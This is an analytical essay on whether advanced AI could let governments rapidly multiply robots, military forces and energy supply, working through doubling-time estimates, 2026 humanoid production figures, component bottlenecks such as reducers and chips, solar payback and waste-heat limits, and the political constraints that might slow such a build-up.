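# Whether governments would use advanced AI to build robot forces and energy supply at speed, and what politics could do to stop them

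## What is the disagreement about?

Researchers disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would set off a rapid build-up of robots, weapons and power plants. The argument that it would starts with labour. A country that wants more factories or warships needs people to design, build and run them, and it has to train those people or take them from other work. If AI systems could do nearly everything that workers now do, including operating robots, a shortage of workers would no longer hold the country back. Robots could build more robots, the power plants to run them and whatever weapons a government ordered. The first state to do this might multiply its industrial and military strength within a few years.

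Many people doubt that governments would use advanced AI to build robot forces and energy supply at speed, for largely unrelated reasons. Some think machines could never multiply that fast. Others accept that they could, but expect permits, budgets, voters, army officers, courts or treaties to obstruct the buildup. Both groups say "it won't happen", so it is easy to mistake an argument about engineering for one about politics.

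### The terms

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. For example, a company's AI system might find a better training method, which the company uses to train a stronger system that finds the next improvement sooner. In 80,000 Hours' 2024 podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the independent researcher Carl Shulman considered AI software that doubles in capability in a year, then in six months, then three, then one. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that can do whatever the most productive people can do.) These improvements could all happen inside data centres.

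An industrial explosion is a rapid rise in physical production that occurs because robots and automated factories build more robots and factories. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a note for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) picture many factories full of different machines, some making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. They point out that no single robot has to copy itself, because the whole collection can reproduce itself. Many of these machines would look nothing like a person.

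Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly. Physical tasks are more varied than AI research tasks, and developers have much less data on how people do them. Also, a company that has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies of it at once, but factories would need years to build millions of humanoid robots, even with a perfected design.

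The usual measure of such growth is the doubling time, the time a quantity such as the number of robots takes to double. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR 2026) reports that the world's stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025, to 5 million. At a steady yearly growth rate $g$, the doubling time is $\ln 2 / \ln(1+g)$, or about eight years at 9%. Davidson and Hadshar put the most recent doubling at six years, so growth in the robot stock has, if anything, slowed a little.

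Doubling time matters a great deal because growth compounds. Ten doublings multiply a stock of machines by about a thousand, which takes eighty years if each doubling takes eight years and ten years if each takes one. If one country starts two years before another, it will have about 19% more machines than its rival with eight-year doublings, but four times as many with one-year doublings. A two-year delay over building permits has the same effect. People who expect fast doublings may therefore think such a delay settles who wins, while those who expect slow ones will regard it as a nuisance.

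A big enough head start would give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to overpower all rivals, including those with nuclear weapons. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, gave the example of a country whose economy suddenly becomes 10 or 100 times larger than another's. Nuclear weapons make such an advantage hard to achieve, because a poor country whose missiles can reach its rival's cities can still deter an attack. The richer country would have to use its wealth to develop a way to stop or destroy those missiles. Shulman accepted in 2024 that AI had not yet changed how well the great powers could deter one another, though he forecast much larger effects later.

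A fast takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI within months or a few years. People use the phrase for two different events. In a fast software takeoff, AI systems improve at that pace, but life in an ordinary town might look the same. In a fast physical takeoff, robots, factories and power supply also grow at a comparable pace. The scenario AI 2027 includes both. AI goes from expert-human level to vastly superhuman within 2027, and in one of two alternative endings the United States then industrialises at great speed. A software takeoff could also happen without a physical one. Politics affects the two differently, because a planning authority can delay a factory but has no say over what happens on computers that are already running.

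Shulman cares about speed because it determines how much anyone can do about the outcome. Governments would have time to learn and respond if AI took 20 years to go from a small part of economic and scientific activity to nearly all of it, but they would have very little if it took two.

A political constraint, finally, is anything in law, institutions, public opinion or diplomacy that delays or blocks a build-up that is technically possible. A shortage of copper is not a political constraint, but a refusal to permit a copper mine is. Shulman's own example was housing. In New York and San Francisco, he said, what amount to legal bans on local building push the price of homes to several times the cost of construction, although builders there know perfectly well how to put up flats. (He doubts that such rules would hold everywhere, because some places would become regulatory havens, permitting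 what others restrict in order to gain from it.)

### A chain of four links

The claim that governments would use advanced AI to build up energy supply and robot forces (military units that consist mainly of uncrewed machines) at speed depends on four things:

1. AI can direct all the physical work.
2. The machines can then multiply quickly.
3. Some government wants this.
4. Nothing political stops it.

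The claim requires all four links to hold. Someone who gives each link a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole claim about 24%, while someone who gives each link 90% should give it about 66%. These percentages are only illustrative, but they show how two people who differ modestly on every link can disagree widely about the conclusion.

AI could direct physical work before good robots exist. In the first stage that Davidson and Hadshar describe, human workers carry phones or other sensors, and AI systems watch their work and advise them in real time. Robots take over the labour later. AI might therefore be able to organise a factory even though today's robots are clumsy, but their clumsiness is evidence against the idea that machines will soon build more machines without human labour.

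The claim requires at least one government to want the build-up and get its way. Even if Californian planning law would stop a robot factory, the claim could still hold if another country with the same technology went ahead. To reject it on political grounds, a sceptic has to show that constraints would hold in every country capable of the build-up, or that those countries would agree to hold back together. Believers, in turn, have to account for the advanced chips and AI systems that a small permissive country would still need. The United States and some of its partners already restrict exports of advanced chips to a number of countries, so a willing host might be unable to get them.

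The links also affect one another. The faster machines can multiply, the more a government stands to gain from them and the more it has to fear from a rival that starts first. Fast multiplication also leaves courts and parliaments less time to act. But it might provoke more resistance than slow growth would, because people notice when factories and power lines appear around them within a year or two.

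Someone can accept the engineering forecast and reject the political one. A roboticist might expect AI to run whole factories, and expect the factories to double in number every year or so once it does, but still think that no government will order an all-out build-up, because the officials who sign the order could lose an election over it or lose control of the machines. She may also think that the courts would obstruct a government that did want one. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this position, writing that none of their stages is inevitable and that people may choose not to pursue explosive expansion beyond a certain point.

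A military historian might hold the opposite view. He believes from reading about arms races that frightened states take any advantage they can get, so he expects some government to want a robot army and to override anyone who resists. But he thinks it will be a very long time before robots can dig mines, make chips and assemble other robots without people. A much better robot hand should weaken the historian's view of robots without changing the roboticist's opinion, while a new arms-control treaty that held for a decade would support her case but not his.

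### Where the debate came from

The current form of the argument draws heavily on Shulman's conversations with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2023. *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* covered the intelligence explosion and the doubling of robot numbers. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Patel drew out the political half of the argument, in which distrust leads the major powers to authorise robot industry and then robot armies. The 80,000 Hours interview in 2024 discussed objections at length, including restrictions on building. In April 2025, AI 2027 turned a version of the argument into a story with specific dates. Davidson and Hadshar published a separate analysis of the physical side in May 2025.

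On the other side, 80,000 Hours lists the economists' main objections: that the tasks AI cannot do will hold back the rest (a Baumol effect), that capable robots do not exist, that chip production is a bottleneck, that customers want a human touch, and that governments will interfere. Only the last is political. Doubters who start from politics emphasize permits, public opposition, military obedience and treaties, and can do so without taking a view on robots.

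Neither side has yet presented its case in a form that adds much to its credibility. An interviewer compiled the list of economists' objections and the guest then answered them, so the list is no substitute for the economists' own statement of their case. The case for a fast build-up consists so far of podcast interviews, a scenario and a research note whose authors call it rough. Wiblin also says Shulman has greatly influenced how people in the AI world picture the future. If he is right, agreement among these works is weaker evidence than it would be if people had reached the same view independently.

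### AI and robots in late 2026

General-purpose robots have not kept up with the rapid rise in software abilities. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) attributes much of the gap to data. Developers train language models on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), while the largest datasets for robot models hold at most a million or so episodes, each a record of a robot attempting one task. Simulated practice is cheaper but often fails to reproduce the messiness of real surroundings. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, and that robot technology takes perhaps one to four years.

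Humanoid robots are the best-known attempt at a general-purpose machine, but there are still few of them. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) estimates that makers shipped just over 22,000 in the first half of 2026. ITHome's *今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), a Chinese news report on later Counterpoint data, puts the total at more than 38,000 by the end of the third quarter. These counts are uncertain. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares Counterpoint's half-year figure with a rival estimate of 19,100 and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone. Even the highest count is far below the 600,000 or more conventional industrial robots that factories installed in 2025, according to IFR.

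Most of the humanoids do no industrial work. Counterpoint Research estimates that over 60% of the half-year's shipments went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, with 13% going to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing and logistics. Factories and warehouses worldwide therefore received about 4,000 machines. ITHome's December report still describes such deployments as proof of concept.

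What the machines can do depends heavily on the job. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes one robot that taps holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a humanoid in a bearing factory that takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15. Xinhua concludes that these robots are "not yet general-purpose workers", and the head of a company that makes sewing robots told the agency that they cannot run a whole production flow without people. According to the Stanford review, some humanoids are ready for simple assembly and inspection, but the barriers to wider use include cost, battery life and safety.

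More data seems to help. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports a claim by the robot maker Figure that its machines completed 56% of household trials in 30 homes they had not trained in, against 9% for a model trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour. The figures are Figure's own, and a robot that fails almost half the time is not much use for housework. Still, so large an improvement in unfamiliar homes is some evidence that spending can reduce the data shortage.

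Growth in robot shipments does not show how fast robots could build robots. Counterpoint's nearly 300% rise in a year implies that half-yearly shipments are doubling about every six months, but from a tiny base and in factories that still depend on people. On government demand, Xinhua reports that China's industry ministry and its state assets regulator have launched a programme to train humanoids in real workplaces, aiming to build capacity to deploy them at the 10,000-unit scale by the end of 2026. This is ordinary industrial policy, far short of an order to multiply the country's industry and army with machines.

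## How fast could robots multiply if politics did not interfere?

People designed, machined and assembled the humanoid robots that factories shipped in 2026. An industrial explosion would need machines to take over that work. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to happen in three stages, each faster than the last.

### The three stages

For the first stage, in which AI systems direct human workers, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain in output by multiplying three factors. Individual advice might double the average worker's output, because studies of particular firms find that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one. Better planning might triple output, since top firms are about three times as productive as average firms. The manual workforce might also double as office workers who lose their jobs to AI join it. The product is 12, which they round to about 10, and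 in a forum summary they suggest that output could rise that much within a few years. This gain can't be repeated, because there is a limit to how efficiently a person can work.

A tenfold gain looks too high. The first two factors overlap, because a top firm is probably ahead partly because it hired the best workers. It may also have better machines, which advice can't supply. Twice as many workers would also need twice as much steel to work on, though some of them could use the existing machines at night. Without the factor for better-run firms, the gain is fourfold, which would still be very large and would require no new robots.

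In the second stage, robots do every job in the chain, from mining ore to assembling more robots, so their numbers can compound. Whether a state could build a robot force within a few years depends mostly on this stage.

The third stage is nanotechnology, machines that build things on a very small scale. Small things are quicker to make, and some living things copy themselves quickly. In good conditions, fruit flies double in number in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore treat days or weeks as the shortest time in which the number of robots could ever double. Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill returned to the case for weekly doublings in the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* The biological comparison is some evidence that physics allows complicated things to copy themselves fast. But an industry has to turn ore into every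 machine it uses, while a laboratory fruit fly eats prepared food and makes only more flies. Nobody knows how to design such tiny machines, so this stage matters little for the first few years.

### How long would the first doubling take?

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways. Both assume today's physical technology, with unlimited AI labour to run it.

One method treats American manufacturing as a single large factory whose product is more factories. In 2022 it used about $5.4 trillion of physical capital (buildings and machines) to add about $2.6 trillion of value. (Davidson and Hadshar write billions by mistake, and their summary table has the ratios for both methods upside down.) If all that value took the form of new buildings and machines, manufacturing could replace its own capital in

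$$T \approx \frac{\text{physical capital}}{\text{value added per year}} = \frac{5.4}{2.6} \approx 2.1 \text{ years}.$$

They then raise this figure a little because complex factories often take more than a year to build. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the labor to make the machines, but they expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh that. Superhuman management might shorten the time by a factor of two to four, so they settle on about a year or less.

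The 2.1 years is the time the capital takes to pay for itself, not the time it takes to double. If new machines start work at once, the doubling time is about 1.4 years (2.1 × ln 2), though wear lengthens it. A bigger problem is that "manufacturing" includes bakeries, which cannot make machines, and leaves out the mines, builders and power stations that a self-copying industry would need.

The other method asks how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could do three times as much by working day and night, and twice as much again if an AI controlled it as well as the most productive workers control their own bodies. It would then do $240,000 of work a year. At a cost of $100,000 per robot,

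$$T \approx \frac{100{,}000}{240{,}000} \approx 0.42 \text{ years, or five months}.$$

Davidson and Hadshar think five months is too short. The $100,000 includes only a small share of the cost of a factory, which the owner pays off over perhaps ten years. If robots double every year, each new factory has to pay for itself in one year, and that part of the cost rises tenfold. Doubling in five months would also mean building factories in weeks, some fifty times faster than now. Both problems become manageable at a doubling time of around two years, so Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to between one and two years. They then halve it, assuming that half the price of a robot now pays for engineers and managers whom AI would replace. The result is again about a year or less, though they trust this method less than the other.

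The conclusions do not quite agree. Both methods give "1 year or less", and the main text puts the first doubling "on the order of a year". But the appendix on the subject concludes with "a few years, rather than months or decades", partly because solar panels, smartphones and electric cars all doubled about every two years for a time.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has since done the first calculation properly in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from all the others. From these he computed the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. His calculation includes the mines and power stations that the first one left out, and bakeries shrink to almost nothing because they contribute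 little to growth. He finds that a fully automated economy could double roughly every year with 2017 production methods. Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories would have no workers. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out capital.

The result holds under several different assumptions. Binder's more technical *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) gives a growth rate of 0.788 a year, or a doubling every ten or eleven months, if equipment runs at emergency rates. If equipment runs at its present rate, and robot bodies and computing both cost ten times the central estimate, doubling takes just over two years. Robots are a small part of the capital that a growing industry needs, so their price matters much less than the second of Davidson and Hadshar's methods implies. Binder calculates that the economy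 would still double every 20 months if people consumed half of the output.

But these rates describe an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools, and Binder finds that its first doubling would take several years. Electricity output would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot numbers would rise much faster, from near zero to tens of millions within a few years, because they start so low. "About a year" and "a few years" can both be right, because the first is the pace of a machine economy once it exists and the second is the time it takes to get there. A state that wanted a large robot force might have one well before its economy had doubled.

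The agreement between the two analyses is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting the capital method, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments. Forethought's podcast *How fast is post-AGI growth?* discusses the same annual figure with Binder as the guest. Both analyses also assume that machines can do every job in the chain.

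Economists usually challenge that assumption. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that "weak links", the tasks in which productivity improves slowly, would restrain explosive growth. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short again. This works if the remaining task is as easy to learn as carrying boxes, but a displaced warehouse worker would need years of training to align the optics in a chip-making machine, so labour for that task would run short much sooner. The speed of growth therefore depends on which tasks are hard to automate, as well as how many.

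### Learning curves

Growth could also speed up as robots became cheaper to make. In many industries, the cost of a product falls by a roughly constant percentage each time production doubles, because firms learn to make it better. This pattern is called a learning curve. For solar energy, the fall has been about 20% per doubling, according to Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?*, and estimates for other industries run from 5% to 40%. At 20%, cost halves after about three doublings and falls by about 90% after ten, which is roughly a thousandfold increase in production. Todd expects an increase of that size to bring the cost of a humanoid down from $100,000 to about $10,000.

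If the cost of making a robot halves, the same industry can make twice as many, and the doubling time halves. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many doublings it takes to halve costs. The estimate is three for the whole economy, one to ten for chemicals, one to 2.5 for hardware and two to ten for energy. Computer chips needed only 0.2, but they are a well-known exception. The only estimate for robots, one doubling, comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not publish the data behind it. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robots would probably need between one and five doublings.

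As an illustration only, suppose a country starts with 100,000 robots, the first doubling takes one year, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. Nine doublings therefore take 5.25 years and increase the number of robots 512-fold, to 51.2 million. Working day and night, they could do the shifts of about 150 million people, nearly as many as are employed in the United States.

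The answer is very sensitive to both assumptions, as the time to reach 51.2 million robots shows:

| Doublings before the doubling time halves | First doubling takes 1 year | First doubling takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 6.0 years |
| 3 | 5.25 years | 15.75 years |
| 5 | 7.0 years | 21.0 years |
| No learning at all | 9.0 years | 27.0 years |

The loose wording of Davidson and Hadshar's conclusion matters because the results depend on how long the first doubling takes. If it takes one year, any of the learning rates they consider likely gives tens of millions of robots within seven years. If it takes "a few years", reaching that number takes more than a decade in most cases, and rivals would have time to respond.

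The illustration becomes unrealistic if extended much further, because its doubling times shrink so fast that the number of robots becomes infinite after six years. Davidson and Hadshar get similarly implausible results when they extend their own curves to about 100 trillion robots, the number that the earth's sunlight could power. At that point, the number of robots doubles in a few hours in their middle case and in less than a second in their aggressive case. They add that factories and infrastructure may have worse learning curves than robots, which could slow the whole process.

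In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder considers three ways besides learning to raise the rate, none of which requires new science: bringing average plants up to the standard of the best, removing whatever a factory contains only for its human workers, and putting up cheaper buildings that wear out sooner.

### Starting from today's factories

A real build-up would begin with people converting existing factories, not with robots copying themselves. The writer Benjamin Todd estimated how many robots the world's car plants could make. They produce about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg of machinery. If half of that capacity carried over to robots weighing 80 kg, the plants could make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion and thinks possible "perhaps in under 5 years". In his much slower alternative, car plants prove unsuitable and output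 doubles every year from 10,000 robots, so reaching a billion takes 17 years. He guesses that help from superintelligent AI could make the process two to ten times faster than past growth.

The weight of the cars a plant makes is a poor guide to how many robots it could make, because much of a car is pressed steel, while a humanoid consists largely of precise joints. A reader of Todd objected that such joints are still hand-built, that materials and suppliers usually limit a factory's output more than the building does, and that going from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years. The reader cites no data, and China's output suggests that the claim about hand-building is already out of date, but the point about suppliers is a good one.

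Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, made a more careful estimate for the research institute Epoch AI. They assume that people run everything and mostly set aside robots building robots, so their figures describe the starting point for an industrial explosion. They find that in past emergencies, a product's yearly growth multiple typically rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. In the Second World War, for example, American fighter production went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold a year, at which rate it doubled every eight months. Synthetic rubber production grew even faster, but the industry still needed four years to get from almost nothing to full scale.

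Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and that funding is unlimited. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would need unusual luck. Drone production could reach 100 to 200 million a year, because workshops can make drones without large purpose-built factories.

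These numbers are far below Todd's billion, but they exceed the illustration's early figures, which reach only 800,000 robots after three years. Ordinary industry under strong demand could therefore outpace self-copying robots at first. The robots' own labour would start to matter once there were millions of them.

China would start such a build-up far ahead. Its makers shipped more than 97% of the world's humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Estimates of the total vary widely. 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, quotes the head of an industry body who puts the Chinese total above 40,000, nearly twice Counterpoint's figure for the whole world. Figures for AgiBot, the largest maker, also differ. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms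 including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* gives 9,700 shipments for the half-year, while An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*, a Vietnamese news report, cites an estimate of 8,400.

On any of these counts, all other countries together shipped about 600 to 1,200 humanoids in six months, including those made by the American companies Tesla, Figure and Agility. Agility's factory has a stated target of 10,000 robots a year, but Denain and Rivière estimate that it currently makes around 150 to 500. A ratio of 97 to 3 is five doublings, which would be a five-year lead at one doubling a year. But shipments are so small that one American factory running at Agility's target would erase much of that lead.

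The gap in ordinary industrial robots is harder to close. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 installed in Chinese factories in 2024 and about 34,000 in American factories. These robots already weld and assemble at scale, and the people who run the plants have experience with automated lines. China has more than 140 humanoid robot makers, Global Times reports, and they can buy parts from suppliers in the same industrial districts.

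Market analysts forecast growth far short of an explosion. The firm Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, according to An ninh Thủ đô.

### What could run short

Most robot components are plentiful. Denain and Rivière report that each year the world makes 7 billion cameras and enough batteries to store 2 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh). If each humanoid carries a 2 kWh battery, the 51.2 million robots in the illustration would need about 5% of one year's battery output.

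The supply of joint parts limits how fast humanoids can be built. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, so each large joint needs a reducer, a precise set of gears that trades speed for force. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 reducers. In Denain and Rivière's parts list, six are planetary reducers, the type used in the thighs, and four are cycloidal, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for about 500,000 humanoids if no other industry gets any. Production in the illustration would reach this limit soon after the third year, and Todd's billion robots would need 2,000 times today's output of planetary reducers.

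The ceiling can rise, since reducers need accuracy to thousandths of a millimetre but no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 under a demand shock. AI labour could help by running the production lines and designing arms that need fewer joints. Better control software can also make up for simple hardware, and companies have already used it to do precise work with plain grippers. But Tesla's current Optimus has human-like hands with roughly 50 actuators (motorised joints) each, and if most makers copied that design, demand for reducers per robot could triple. The supply of such hands is growing, though. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* reports that one AgiBot spin-off has built more than 15,000.

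Robot motors usually contain rare-earth magnets, and China makes about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025 Beijing began to require export licences for several rare earths and for magnets that contain them, and Elon Musk told investors that month that the rule was affecting work on Optimus. The ores are not especially scarce, but other countries lack the plants to refine them and make the magnets. AI labour could help to build and run those plants. Engineers can also use motors without rare earths, though the robots would be heavier. For a few years, an American build-up would still depend on Chinese magnets or have to use worse motors. It would also have fewer finished robots and parts to import, because Washington banned some Chinese humanoids, four-legged robots and related components on security grounds in late July 2026, An ninh Thủ đô reports.

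Making more reducers and motors requires more machine tools, the machines that cut and grind metal into exact shapes. Machine tools are also needed to make other machine tools, and Binder lists them among the initial shortages. AI could quickly relieve this shortage up to a point, because a tool that now stands idle at night could run around the clock if a robot loaded it. After that, factories would have to build more machine tools to keep expanding production.

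Raw materials limit growth less than energy does. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder estimates that worsening ores would make copper, nickel, lead and zinc two to three times as capital-intensive to mine over the first several doublings, but would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, energy is the tightest limit with current technology.

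Chips are the most disputed item. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* assumes that one quadrillion operations a second is enough to match a human brain. If each robot needs that much computing power, the 51.2 million robots would require about 1.7 million of today's eight-chip servers, costing some $470 billion. That is less than a third of the cost of the robots' bodies at $30,000 each. But plausible estimates of the brain's computing power differ by up to a factor of 10,000. If the robots needed a hundred times more computing power than assumed, the servers would cost $47 trillion and chip production would limit how fast robots could multiply.

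A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* doubted that the most advanced chip plants could double their output every year. Binder answered that chips are a small part of total capital and that builders can make up for long lead times by starting more plants at once. The reader still doubted that money alone could speed up such a complex industry. Binder accepts that his tables may hide a chip shortage inside a larger sector, so the question is still open. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a loop in which robots could in principle build and run chip factories themselves, but each cycle would include the time to build a factory. Another reader suggested that production of older, coarser chips would be much easier to scale up, and these might be enough for the robots' joints, though perhaps not for the AI that directs them.

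AI labour should help most with dexterity. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, and that hardware is already good enough, since people with simple split-hook prostheses farm and weld. The argument is persuasive about control but less useful on wear and breakdowns. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, many industrial customers expect 99.99% reliability, or about one minute of failure a week, and Agility has reached it only in some specific applications. Even a brilliant designer has to run joints for a long time to find out whether they last 10,000 hours. A contributor to Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* thinks humanoids are nowhere near what is needed, and points out that Waymo has working self-driving cars but will still take years to replace most taxis.

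Finally, factories take time to build. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is possible in China with unlimited money, though ten to twelve is usual, while most Western countries need more than two years. Labour would not limit the early stages, since factories for 10 million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 builders and at most 120,000 operating staff. AI could plan the work and robot crews could work through the night, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that they could finish a plant in three to six months. That would save a few months in China and well over a year in the West. Western countries can already save much of that time by converting old car plants, which takes six to ten months, but the number of these plants is limited.

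## How fast can states add energy and computing power?

Binder ranked energy as the tightest physical limit on an automated economy, but robots would use fairly little of it. If a humanoid's 2 kWh battery lasts four hours, the robot draws 500 watts, so the 51.2 million robots in the earlier illustration would draw about 26 gigawatts (GW, billions of watts) if they all worked at once. Their 1.7 million servers, at roughly 10 kilowatts each, would need another 17 GW, excluding cooling. China added more than ten times the combined 43 GW in generating capacity in 2025. Most of the energy demand in an industrial explosion would come from the mines, smelters and factories needed to make the robots.

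### How many doublings are possible?

Shulman gave 80,000 Hours a rough estimate of how far energy use could grow. He put present human use on the order of $10^{13}$ watts and the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere at about $2 \times 10^{17}$ watts. He imagines an economy that captures 5% or 10% of that sunlight. Five per cent is $10^{16}$ watts, a thousand times his figure for present use, or ten doublings. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put present use at 633 exajoules a year, or $2 \times 10^{13}$ watts, which reduces the increase to 500-fold, or about nine doublings.

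At a constant growth rate $r$, a 500-fold rise takes

$$t = \frac{\ln 500}{r}.$$

World energy use grew by 2.14% a year between 1964 and 2024, and at that rate the rise would take about 290 years. With one doubling a year it would take nine. Nachtrieb and Smith also consider growth of 15% a year, the recent rate for data centres, which gives about 41 years. If that rate held, they calculate, AI would use as much electricity as the rest of the world combined by about 2050. That is a long time to extend a five-year trend. (Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would gain if industry moved into space, but the algebra is sound.)

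Divided among eight billion people, $10^{16}$ watts is over a million watts each. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so Shulman estimates this would support the equivalent of 50,000 brains per person. Today's chips are much less efficient than brains. He thinks Nvidia's H100 does about as many operations a second as a brain, but it draws up to 700 watts, so a million watts would run only about 1,400 of them.

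Capturing 5% of the sunlight would also take an enormous area. *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) gives the efficiency of commercial silicon panels as just under 25%. Such panels would have to cover about a fifth of the planet, an area equal to two-thirds of its land, even if clouds and air blocked no light. The last few doublings therefore depend on much better panels, panels floating at sea, or another source such as nuclear power. But a state that wants to multiply its industry within a few years needs only the first three or four doublings, and there is plenty of sunlight for those.

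### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, which the Earth has to radiate into space. Shulman expects this to set the upper limit on industry on the planet. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a simple formula for the warming. If technology releases $Q$ watts per square metre, averaged over the whole surface, the temperature rises by

$$\Delta T = T_0\left[\left(1 + \frac{4Q}{(1-A)S}\right)^{1/4} - 1\right].$$

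Here $T_0$ is the Earth's present average temperature (288 kelvin, or 15 °C), $S$ is the strength of sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre) and $A$ is the share of sunlight that it reflects, about 0.3. The fourth root appears because a body radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature.

$Q$ is now 0.04, compared with 2.7 for the extra heating from greenhouse gases. It would match that heating after about six doublings of energy use. At $10^{16}$ watts, $Q$ is about 20 and the formula gives nearly 6 °C of warming. Balbi and Lingam treat 6 °C as the danger threshold because ecological models suggest that a rapid rise of that size could cause biodiversity to collapse. Shulman's upper figure of 10% would mean about 11 °C, close to the level at which heat stress could make large regions uninhabitable for people. Nachtrieb and Smith set their heat limit far too high, at the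 boiling point of water.

These figures are based on nuclear or fossil energy, which releases heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar panels use light that would mostly have warmed the ground, so they add heat only if they are darker than the surface they cover. Balbi and Lingam find that perfectly black and perfectly efficient panels would add heat equal to 30% of the power they produce. But at 25% efficiency, panels have to cover four times as much surface for the same power, and in this simple model the advantage over nuclear energy disappears. Panels at sea should add less heat, because water is already dark.

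Waste heat therefore limits the final size of an industrial explosion much more than its growth in the first few years. One country's waste heat also warms every other country. Shulman suggests that states might one day trade heat quotas, much as some now trade carbon permits.

### The energy cost of solar panels

A solar industry could in principle power its own growth, but each panel first has to generate as much energy as went into making it. Philipps and Warmuth put this energy payback time at about one year, out of a working life of about 20. The payback time depends heavily on sunshine. *India offers fastest energy payback on silicon solar rooftop systems* (pv magazine India, 2021) gives 0.44 years in India and 1.42 years in Canada for the same Chinese-made panel.

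Suppose that a solar industry runs entirely on its own panels and spends a share $s$ of their output on making more. If new panels start work at once,

$$T_{\text{double}} \approx \frac{T_{\text{payback}} \times \ln 2}{s}.$$

With a one-year payback and all the output reinvested, the industry doubles every eight months. If it has to send four-fifths of its electricity to robots, smelters and data centres, doubling takes three and a half years. If it reinvests everything but half a year passes between spending the energy to make a panel and switching it on, it doubles about every twelve months. With the same delay but the Indian payback time, it doubles every seven months.

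Shulman concedes that rapid expansion lengthens the payback time, because panel factories, like robot factories, would have to repay their own cost much sooner than usual. He still expects innovation to reduce the doubling time for energy to about a month. His main evidence is that the price of solar panels fell from about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to about $1. Silicon use also fell, from around 16 grams per watt in 2004 to 2 grams in 2024, according to Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report*, but that saving took twenty years. A one-month doubling would require a payback time of about six weeks, no electricity used for anything except further expansion, and almost no delay in installing the panels. Doubling times of seven months to a few years are much easier to defend on present evidence.

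The limit hardly matters at first, because a state can make solar panels with electricity from coal. If a panel takes one year to generate the energy used to make it, the panels China installed in 2025 took about a quarter as much energy to make as its whole solar fleet produces in a year, so China had enough energy to make more.

### China and the United States

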